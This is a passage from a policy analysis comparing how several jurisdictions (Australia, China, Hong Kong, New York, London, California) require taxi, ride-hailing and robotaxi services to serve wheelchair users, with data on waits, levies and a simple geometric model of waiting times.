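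Australia's federal government is also preparing a national Automated Vehicle Safety Law, which would make a company responsible for the safety of each automated driving system and give a national regulator power over it. States would keep much of their control over passenger services. The 2025 guidelines from La Trobe University go much further on accessibility than either existing law, but they are voluntary. Ministers could make some of them binding by updating the 2002 standards to cover robotaxis explicitly, which would be simpler than adding accessibility to a law about safe driving.

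### China and Hong Kong

Mainland China has had fully driverless robotaxis in several cities for years, so its rules already affect passengers. In December 2023 the Ministry of Transport issued trial safety guidelines that let fully automated taxis operate in approved areas with at least one remote safety worker for every three vehicles. Many companies would prefer fewer staff per vehicle, but the ratio could help passengers who need to speak to someone quickly. However, the requirement is meant to ensure safe driving, and remote staff cannot physically help passengers get into a vehicle.

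China covers accessibility in a separate law on barrier-free environments, in force since September 2023. A proportion of new buses, trains and other public transport vehicles must meet accessibility standards. The law tells local governments to plan for a suitable number of accessible taxis, but it doesn't define that number or require each company to supply them. It encourages travel apps to become accessible, whereas the European Accessibility Act requires it. Unusually, public prosecutors can bring a case when a breach harms the public interest, so enforcement need not depend on a passenger having the time and money to sue.

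Hong Kong uses pilot permits, somewhat like Britain's. Its regulations on autonomous vehicles took effect in March 2024, and the Transport Department can attach conditions to each pilot. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxi, received the first permit that year. Hong Kong's Disability Discrimination Ordinance bars service providers, including transport operators, from discriminating against disabled people, unless the change a disabled person needs would cause unjustifiable hardship. Robotaxi operators would probably rely on the hardship defence if someone asked for a ramp.

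### Who checks

| Place | Binding | Advisory | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Published reports; local consent; parts of the Equality Act | Accessibility plans; the advisory panel | DVSA, with TfL or the local council before a permit |
| European Union | Accessible booking apps, probably; wheelchair access on large city buses | The 2020 ethics recommendations; the Joint Research Centre's advice | National authorities |
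| Australia | The 2002 transport standards, including taxis | The 2025 guidelines | The Human Rights Commission and courts, after a complaint |
| Mainland China | A share of accessible public transport vehicles; local planning for accessible taxis | Accessible travel apps | Local governments and public prosecutors |
| Hong Kong | Permit conditions; the discrimination ordinance | A code of practice for pilots | The Transport Department; the Equal Opportunities Commission, after a complaint |

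Australia has a stronger rule than Britain but weaker enforcement. Britain's DVSA will visit an operator's premises and inspect its vehicles before a service starts, and can suspend the permit later, while an Australian passenger has to begin a legal dispute. But DVSA can enforce only what the permit contains. If British permits required equal waits for accessible rides, as Australia does of taxi networks, DVSA could check waiting times by sending a wheelchair user and a blind passenger to book rides before each renewal.

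## Which kinds of requirement get people served?

Few cities have had robotaxis long enough to show which rules work. Taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers offer better evidence, because regulators have spent years trying to make them accessible to wheelchair users. London required every taxi to be accessible. New York let ride-hailing companies choose between a quota of accessible trips and a limit on waiting times, and California put a levy on rides.

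### Six ways to write a requirement

A lawmaker can regulate the vehicle, the fleet, the service passengers get, how a company makes decisions, what it publishes, or what it pays. The clauses in the table are invented, though some use numbers from real rules.

| Form | Sample clause | What a regulator checks | How to comply without serving anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle design rule | Every new vehicle must have a ramp and a wheelchair space | One vehicle, with a tape measure | Fit the ramp but provide nobody to fasten the wheelchair |
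| Fleet quota | 20 per cent of vehicles must be wheelchair-accessible | Vehicle registrations | Keep the accessible cars busy with other passengers |
| Service outcome | Wheelchair users may not wait more than 10 per cent longer than other riders | Trip logs and test bookings | Leave out requests that never got a car |
| Process duty | The company must consult disabled people before choosing a vehicle | Minutes, and what changed afterwards | Hold the meeting and change nothing |
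| Public reporting | The company must publish accessible requests, rides and waits every quarter | Whether the report matches the logs | Publish an accurate report of no rides |
| Levy | The company pays 10 cents a trip into a fund for accessible rides | Money paid in and rides paid for | Pay the levy while the fund sits unspent |

Most of these gaps have turned up in real programmes. New York's Green Rides rule requires Uber and Lyft to send a growing share of their trips to cars that are either electric or wheelchair-accessible, reaching all trips in 2030. Wood (2023), policy director at New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, a legal advocacy group, objected that a company could meet the rule with electric cars alone, without adding any accessible trips. The companies passed the 15 per cent target for 2025, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026),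 but the number of accessible for-hire cars fell by 4 per cent in the year to June 2025, according to City of New York figures. The fall may have other causes, but the rule did not prevent it.

Definitions can also weaken a service rule. SBCAG's *TNC Access for All Cycle 6 Guidelines and Application* (2024) explains that California's programme counts a ride from a locally funded provider as "on-demand" if the provider can fulfil the request within 24 hours, so a van that came the next morning would qualify.

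Process duties are even easier to satisfy. Ride-hailing companies that claim money from the Californian programme must show that they have told disabled people about their accessible cars. They reported 500 such contacts in five years, 272 of them emails, but gave no measure of whether anyone learned about the service as a result. Reporting duties have a similar weakness if few people can read the reports. SFMTA's *Are Ride-hail Companies Serving Wheelchair Users in San Francisco?* says that the companies filed their figures to a small group in a difficult format. The agency needed volunteers from a consulting firm to turn the filings into public charts.

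Of the six kinds of requirement, only the service outcome measures whether somebody got a ride, and only if the regulator counts unanswered requests.

### London: a ramp in every taxi

Every licensed London taxi must be able to carry a passenger seated in a wheelchair. A wheelchair user can therefore hail any black cab, without booking or waiting for a special one.

Browning (2026), in *Black cabs fill public transport gap for UK wheelchair users*, reports a survey of 1,000 people in Britain who use a wheelchair or know someone who does. Thirty-seven per cent said they had used black cabs because crowding had blocked the wheelchair spaces on buses and trains, and 23 per cent called black cabs their main alternative when public transport failed. Freenow, a taxi app owned by Lyft, paid for the survey and had an interest in the result, because it wants Transport for London and the mayor to give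 the accessible fleet more financial help. Some respondents also did not use a wheelchair. The survey still suggests that an accessible taxi is a useful backup when a lift breaks down or a bus is full.

London's rule sets no standard for waiting times, and there appear to be no published figures on how long wheelchair users wait for a cab. It also covers only taxis, so private hire cars, including Uber's, need no ramp. The number of licensed taxis in the city has fallen from more than 20,000 in the mid-2010s to fewer than 15,000 now, so the rule covers a shrinking part of the market. A design rule for robotaxis would have the same problem if operators could choose a licence it did not cover.

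### New York: a quota or a waiting time

New York's for-hire companies, which include Uber, Lyft and hundreds of small car services, rarely carried people in their wheelchairs before 2019. When NYLPI tried to book accessible cars through Uber and Lyft, no car was available 70 per cent of the time, according to its report *Left Behind* (2018). It found none at either of the city's two major airports.

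Rules that took effect in January 2019 gave each company a choice. It could send a rising share of all its trips to accessible cars, starting at 5 per cent and reaching 25 per cent in 2022. Or it could work with an approved dispatcher that initially had to answer 60 per cent of accessible requests within 15 minutes and 90 per cent within 30.

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *FHV Compliance with Wheelchair Accessibility Requirements* (2019) covers the first six months. Companies that provided 99 per cent of all trips chose the waiting-time option. The other 156 companies were subject to the quota, and 122 of them (78 per cent) missed even the 5 per cent level.

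This comparison of the two rules is not fair, because firms that did nothing came under the quota automatically, so that group probably included many small car services that had ignored the whole scheme. The large companies' choice of the waiting-time rule is more informative. At 2023 traffic levels, a 25 per cent quota would have meant about 63 million trips a year in accessible cars, most of them for passengers who did not need one. The waiting-time rule let the companies buy only as many accessible cars as they needed to answer requests.

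Service then improved quickly. The number of accessible for-hire cars on the road grew more than tenfold in a year, to 579 in June 2019. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) puts the number at nearly 6,000 in 2023. In May 2019 about half of the people who requested an accessible car from Uber or Lyft waited more than 15 minutes, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of other riders. By December 2023 both companies answered over 96 per cent of accessible requests within 15 minutes.

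The waiting-time rule was not the only reason for the improvement. In August 2018 the city paused new for-hire licences but exempted accessible cars, which gave anyone adding a car a strong reason to buy one with a ramp. The commission credits both measures.

Some firms complied mainly on paper. A dispatcher called Exit Luxury signed up 239 companies. For June 2019, it reported four accessible requests and two completed rides, though its data were incomplete. Some apps hid the accessible option in a settings menu, and some companies told wheelchair users to email the dispatcher instead. Any requests these obstacles prevented could not be counted as late.

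Since 2025 dispatchers have had to answer at least 90 per cent of accessible requests in under ten minutes. Requests that the passenger cancels within those ten minutes do not count, which is fair when people change their minds but also excludes anyone who sees a long wait on the screen and gives up. A dispatcher that misses the standard has 30 days to recover. After that the city can withdraw its approval and put it under the 25 per cent quota, which a large company would take more seriously than most fines.

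Wheelchair users still wait longer for Uber and Lyft rides, according to a 2026 NYLPI report that used the commission's data and is described in New York Evening Mail's *Wheelchair users face double wait times for Uber Lyft rides*. The average recorded wait was 4.3 minutes for Uber's accessible cars and 2.3 for its other cars. For Lyft, it was 9 minutes and 4.1. Uber replied that drivers often help wheelchair users board before starting the trip in the app, which makes the recorded wait longer. That is plausible, and the 2025 rules should settle it, because companies must now report when the car reaches the pickup point.

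### What it cost to convert New York's taxis

New York set a quota for accessible yellow taxis and backed it with a levy. A class action settlement in 2014 committed the city to making half of the taxis accessible. The city missed its deadlines until a court intervened in August 2024, and it reached the target only in 2025. By the end of that year, more than 6,000 accessible taxis were in service, about 56 per cent of the active fleet.

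Passengers paid for this through a surcharge, which began at 30 cents a trip in 2015 and rose to $1 in December 2022. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Taxicab and Street Hail Livery Improvement Funds Report to City Council* (2026) shows that the surcharge had raised about $331 million by the end of 2025 and that $328 million had been paid out. Taxi owners received $198 million, drivers $78 million and the telephone dispatch service for accessible taxis $52 million.

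Until April 2025, drivers earned their share for each trip in an accessible taxi, whether or not the passenger used a wheelchair. That encouraged them to drive accessible cars but gave them no extra reason to answer a wheelchair user's call. The city now pays drivers $10 for accessible trips booked through a call centre instead, which fits the purpose of the payment much better.

Income from a levy on trips also falls when people take fewer trips. Taxi trips in 2021 were 64 per cent below their 2019 level, and the fund's income fell from $31 million to $11 million. In 2024 the commission projected that the fund would run out of money by the end of 2025. It kept the surcharge at $1 but cut other payments and closed the dispatch service. Gothamist's *NYC taxi riders with disabilities say changes to city program may mean worse service* reports advocates' fears about that closure. The commission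 replied that most people had already moved to other services, since for-hire cars received 55,000 of the 62,500 accessible requests made each month.

The dispatch figures show that a quota can do little to shorten waits. The median wait for an accessible taxi through the service fell only from 12 minutes 22 seconds in the year to June 2021 to 11 minutes 25 seconds in the year to June 2025, while the city was spending heavily on conversions. Uber's average wait was less than half as long, although New York's two accessible fleets were then not far apart in size, with 5,294 taxis and 7,439 for-hire cars. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a median and the other an average. Taxis also spend much of their time looking for street hails, mostly in Manhattan. A wheelchair user there can now hail more than half of the taxis that pass, but someone phoning from elsewhere in the city gained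 less than a minute.

### California: ten cents a trip

California's Senate Bill 1376 (2018) created the Access for All programme, under which ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft collect 10 cents on every trip that starts in the state. A company can keep some of that money if it spends it on accessible service, and local transport agencies distribute the rest to other providers.

Suppose a company collects $1 million in a county in three months and spends $600,000 on accessible rides there. If it passes the state's tests, it keeps $600,000 and hands over the other $400,000; otherwise it hands over the full $1 million. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires evidence of "the presence and availability of drivers" with accessible vehicles, better service than in the previous quarter, publicity and full accounts.

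The tests get harder over time. In San Francisco, a company claiming for the first time must complete half of the accessible rides requested. Half of the completed rides must arrive within 15 minutes and 80 per cent within 30. By the eighth quarter, the company must complete 75 per cent of requested rides, with 75 per cent of those completed arriving within 15 minutes and 90 per cent within 30. Other counties have longer time limits, such as 25 and 50 minutes in Los Angeles.

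The *2024 Annual Benchmark Report* (Jew, Thoron and Huneycutt, 2025) sets out the results for the state's Public Utilities Commission. People requested 152,159 accessible rides in the year to June 2024, and the companies completed 91,056 of them, or 60 per cent. Passengers cancelled about a quarter of the requests, and no driver accepted 14 per cent. Service has improved since the programme began in 2019, when the companies completed only 19 per cent of accessible requests, but the completion rate is still well below the 96 per cent for other rides.

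In California, people wait at least twice as long for accessible rides as for other rides, compared with about twice as long in New York. The Californian figures in the table are medians, from early 2022 for accessible rides and from a year around that date for other rides. The New York figures are averages.

| Service | Wheelchair-accessible ride | Other rides | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, New York | 4.3 min | 2.3 min | 1.9 |
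| Lyft, New York | 9 min | 4.1 min | 2.2 |
| Uber, San Francisco | 13 min | 5 min | 2.6 |
| Lyft, San Francisco | 13 min | 6 min | 2.2 |
| Uber, Los Angeles | 24 min | 9 min | 2.7 |
| Lyft, Los Angeles | 21 min | 8 min | 2.6 |
| Uber, Ventura County | 21 min | 14 min | 1.5 |

Neither state's time limits compare wheelchair users' waits with other riders', so a company can meet the limits even if wheelchair users wait longer. In Los Angeles the limit is 25 minutes, while other passengers wait eight or nine. By mid-2024 the median wait there for an accessible ride had fallen to 17 minutes on Uber and 19 on Lyft, though the limit did not require waits that short.

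The timing test also leaves out rides that never happen. Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* describes a dispute over which trips count. A company can stop paying the levy in a county for a year if it meets the response time for 80 per cent of trips. The statutory threshold applies to trips "requested", but the commission counts only completed trips. If a company completes 75 of every 100 requests and 80 per cent of those are on time, only 60 of the 100 people got a car on time. Disability groups asked the commission to reconsider. It refused in 2022, partly because they had objected too late and partly because a ride that never arrives has no response time. A regulator could avoid this problem by treating an unanswered request as late. SFMTA had also warned that leaving these trips out distorted the picture of the service.

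Companies can also avoid the tests by not claiming the money. Uber claimed for 13 counties in early 2021. The tests became stricter in April 2022, and in the year to June 2024 the two companies claimed for only three counties, Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Mateo. The commission's staff found no significant accessible service where companies had not claimed. Stricter tests may therefore have improved service in the big cities while reducing the area that had any. Companies in New York could not opt out in this way, because any company that left the waiting-time scheme had to meet the quota.

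### Where California's money went

By June 2023 the programme had collected $87.4 million. The companies had kept $28.1 million for their own accessible service, and local agencies were due $35.7 million across four rounds of grants. Another $0.8 million went to audits, and the commission set aside the remaining $22.8 million for a statewide organisation to spend in counties without a local one.

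Grants did not always lead to rides. San Francisco's transport agency received about $4 million in the year to June 2024 but awarded none of it that year, because it had no dedicated staff member to run the programme. Allocating money by where trips start also leaves rural areas with very little. Seven counties where at least a tenth of residents have difficulty walking, more than 20,000 people in total, had about $700 available between them.

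The programme paid $158 for each ride-hailing trip it funded in the year to June 2024, whereas the national average for on-request, door-to-door public transport was $53.50 in 2021. The full cost was higher, because the state had reimbursed only $43 million of the $73 million that the companies said they had spent since 2019. Trips cost this much mainly because Uber and Lyft pay contractors to keep accessible vans available whether or not anybody calls. More rides per van would lower the cost of each trip.

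The number of accessible trips is still small. CPUC's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Access for All Program* (2025) counts 199,343 accessible trips by ride-hailing companies between July 2019 and June 2025, and 72,299 by local providers. Seamless Bay Area's *California’s Access for All program* compares the companies' roughly 100,000 trips a year across the state with more than 500,000 on San Francisco's own transport service for disabled people.

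The levy was due to end in January 2026, and supporters of an extension warned legislators that ride-hailing companies might then stop offering accessible rides (California State Assembly, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, 2025). The state extended the levy to 2032 (CPUC, *Decision Closing Proceeding*, 2026). After six years the service apparently still depended on the subsidy. Uber told the commission in 2025 that it did not have enough accessible vehicles to meet demand and asked for taxis with ramps to count. A draft decision proposed allowing this (CPUC, *Decision Granting Petition for Modification of Decision 20-03-007 by Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2025). Taxi drivers called the idea a "mixed blessing" because it would bring them work but might let Uber lure away their regular customers.

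Robotaxi operators do not appear to pay the levy, because it applies to ride-hailing companies and Waymo carries passengers under a charter permit. If robotaxis take riders from Uber and Lyft, the fund will shrink as New York's did.

### Why a quota does not give equal waits

Geometry explains much of the gap. Suppose n idle cars are scattered at random over an area A, and the company sends the nearest one. The chance that no car is within a distance r of the passenger is e^(−πr²n/A). Integrating this chance over all distances gives an average distance to the nearest car of 0.5 × √(A/n).

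In a city of 160 km², about the land area of Washington, DC, with a fleet of 200 cars, the nearest car is on average 0.5 × √(160 ÷ 200) = 0.45 km away. If 20 per cent of the fleet is accessible, a wheelchair user can use only 40 cars, and the nearest is on average 0.5 × √(160 ÷ 40) = 1.0 km away, about 2.2 times as far. If cars cover a kilometre in four minutes, the wheelchair user waits four minutes on average, and other riders wait just under two.

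The ratio depends only on the accessible share of the fleet.

| Accessible share | Wheelchair user's distance ÷ other riders' |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 |
| 7% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

The calculation assumes that each car is equally likely to be anywhere in the city, that accessible cars are as likely to be idle as the rest, and that waiting time is proportional to distance. Real waits also include a minute or so while the system finds a car. This delay is the same for everybody, so it brings the ratio of waiting times closer to one. The calculation also ignores the chance that two people want the same car at once, which matters most when there are few cars.

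About 7 per cent of New York's for-hire cars are accessible, so the formula predicts that wheelchair users would wait 3.8 times as long as others. The measured ratios are 1.9 and 2.2. Part of the difference probably comes from the fixed minutes in each wait. The rest suggests that companies can do better than chance by managing their accessible cars differently when a rule requires them to improve service.

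One method is to reserve accessible cars for wheelchair users. Suppose that half of the 200 cars are busy at rush hour. If the 40 accessible cars take any passenger, 20 of them are idle, along with 80 others. If the company reserves them, nearly all 40 are idle, but the other 160 must make all the ordinary trips, and only 60 of those are idle.

| Arrangement at rush hour | Other riders | Wheelchair users | Ratio |
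|---|---|---|---|
| 40 accessible cars, open to everyone | 0.63 km | 1.41 km | 2.2 |
| 40 accessible cars, reserved | 0.82 km | 1.00 km | 1.2 |
| 50 accessible cars, reserved | 0.89 km | 0.89 km | 1.0 |

Reserving a quarter of this fleet makes waits equal, but everyone else's car comes from about 40 per cent further away, and most of the reserved cars stand idle. California's $158 rides reflect the same trade-off. A company could ease this trade-off by letting other passengers use the reserved cars in quiet hours.

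The distance to the nearest car also depends on where the cars wait. With 40 cars, it would average 0.77 km if they were parked on a regular grid and 1.0 km if they were parked at random. If all wheelchair users' requests came from one half of the city, parking the 40 cars at random in that half would make the average 0.71 km, but a wheelchair user who called from the other half would wait much longer.

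A quota therefore fixes the number of accessible cars but not the other factors that determine how long riders wait. A rule on wait times lets the operator choose among buying more accessible cars, reserving them for riders who need them, and positioning them better. The last two should be easier for a driverless fleet than for Uber, because software decides where driverless cars go.

### Mandate now, or phase in?

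The remaining dispute, which divided the witnesses in Washington, is about when a duty to carry wheelchair users should start. If an early duty delays the introduction of the vehicles, blind passengers lose most, and older people who have stopped driving, or should, lose journeys too. Wheelchair users benefit only if the delay leads to a better vehicle.

The opposing fear is that an inaccessible fleet will become permanent. The National Council on Disability (NCD, 2025), which advises the US government, wants companies to address access while they design and test automated vehicles, not through later retrofits. New York's experience supports this. Converting the city's taxis took over a decade of litigation and a third of a billion dollars. Its taxi commission also found that the big ride-hailing apps made no significant effort to carry people in wheelchairs as they grew, and NYLPI's failed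 bookings in 2018 support that finding.

General discrimination law has not made up for the lack of a specific rule. Residents of Westchester County, just north of New York City, sued Lyft over the lack of accessible cars. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Lyft, finding that the residents' proposals for adding such cars were not reasonable, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Lyft In Wheelchair Access, Disability Bias Suit*. Lyft was running thousands of accessible trips in New York City, which had a specific rule.

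New York also gives some support for phasing the duty in, because the 2019 rules came years after Uber arrived and still changed the service within months. But drivers there could buy converted minivans immediately. Nobody sells a driverless car that a wheelchair user can ride in alone, so a late rule for robotaxis could not change the service until one was available.

The two sides are partly arguing about different duties. One is to give wheelchair users a ride, which a company can do from its first day by paying human drivers with accessible vans, as Nevada's law expects. This need not delay service for blind passengers. The other duty is to carry wheelchair users in the driverless cars themselves, which takes more time. An immediate rule on wait times for the first duty and a deadline for the second would protect both groups.

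The immediate duty looks affordable. In New York, about 0.26 per cent of for-hire trips are requests for an accessible car (55,000 a month out of roughly 21 million). At that rate, Waymo would have received about 4,000 accessible requests alongside its 1.5 million Californian rides in September 2026. Serving them at $158 each would have cost about $640,000, or 42 cents for each ordinary ride. Demand could be higher if the service were good, and a small operator starting in a new city would pay more per ride.

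Human-driven vans would not be enough by themselves. On these figures Waymo would spend under $8 million a year on them, far less than it costs to develop a new car, so it could reasonably decide to pay for vans forever. Wheelchair users would then have a ride, but without the privacy and independence from drivers that many passengers value in a robotaxi. This is an argument for setting a deadline as well.

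A fixed deadline may arrive before any suitable vehicle is available. Washington's failed bill set a final date but would have applied the requirement sooner if an accessible robotaxi entered service elsewhere. A regulator could also tie fleet growth to accessibility. New York did this almost by accident when it paused new for-hire licences for all but accessible cars, and the accessible fleet grew from 263 at the end of 2018 to nearly 6,000 five years later.

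A city could let any robotaxi operator start with a few hundred cars and allow more only while wheelchair users' waits stayed close to everyone else's. Additional permits could go to accessible vehicles first. Blind passengers would have a service from the beginning. A company that neglected wheelchair users could not expand, but its existing passengers would keep their service. An operator might settle for a small, profitable fleet in the richest districts, so the starting allowance would have to be too small to satisfy one.
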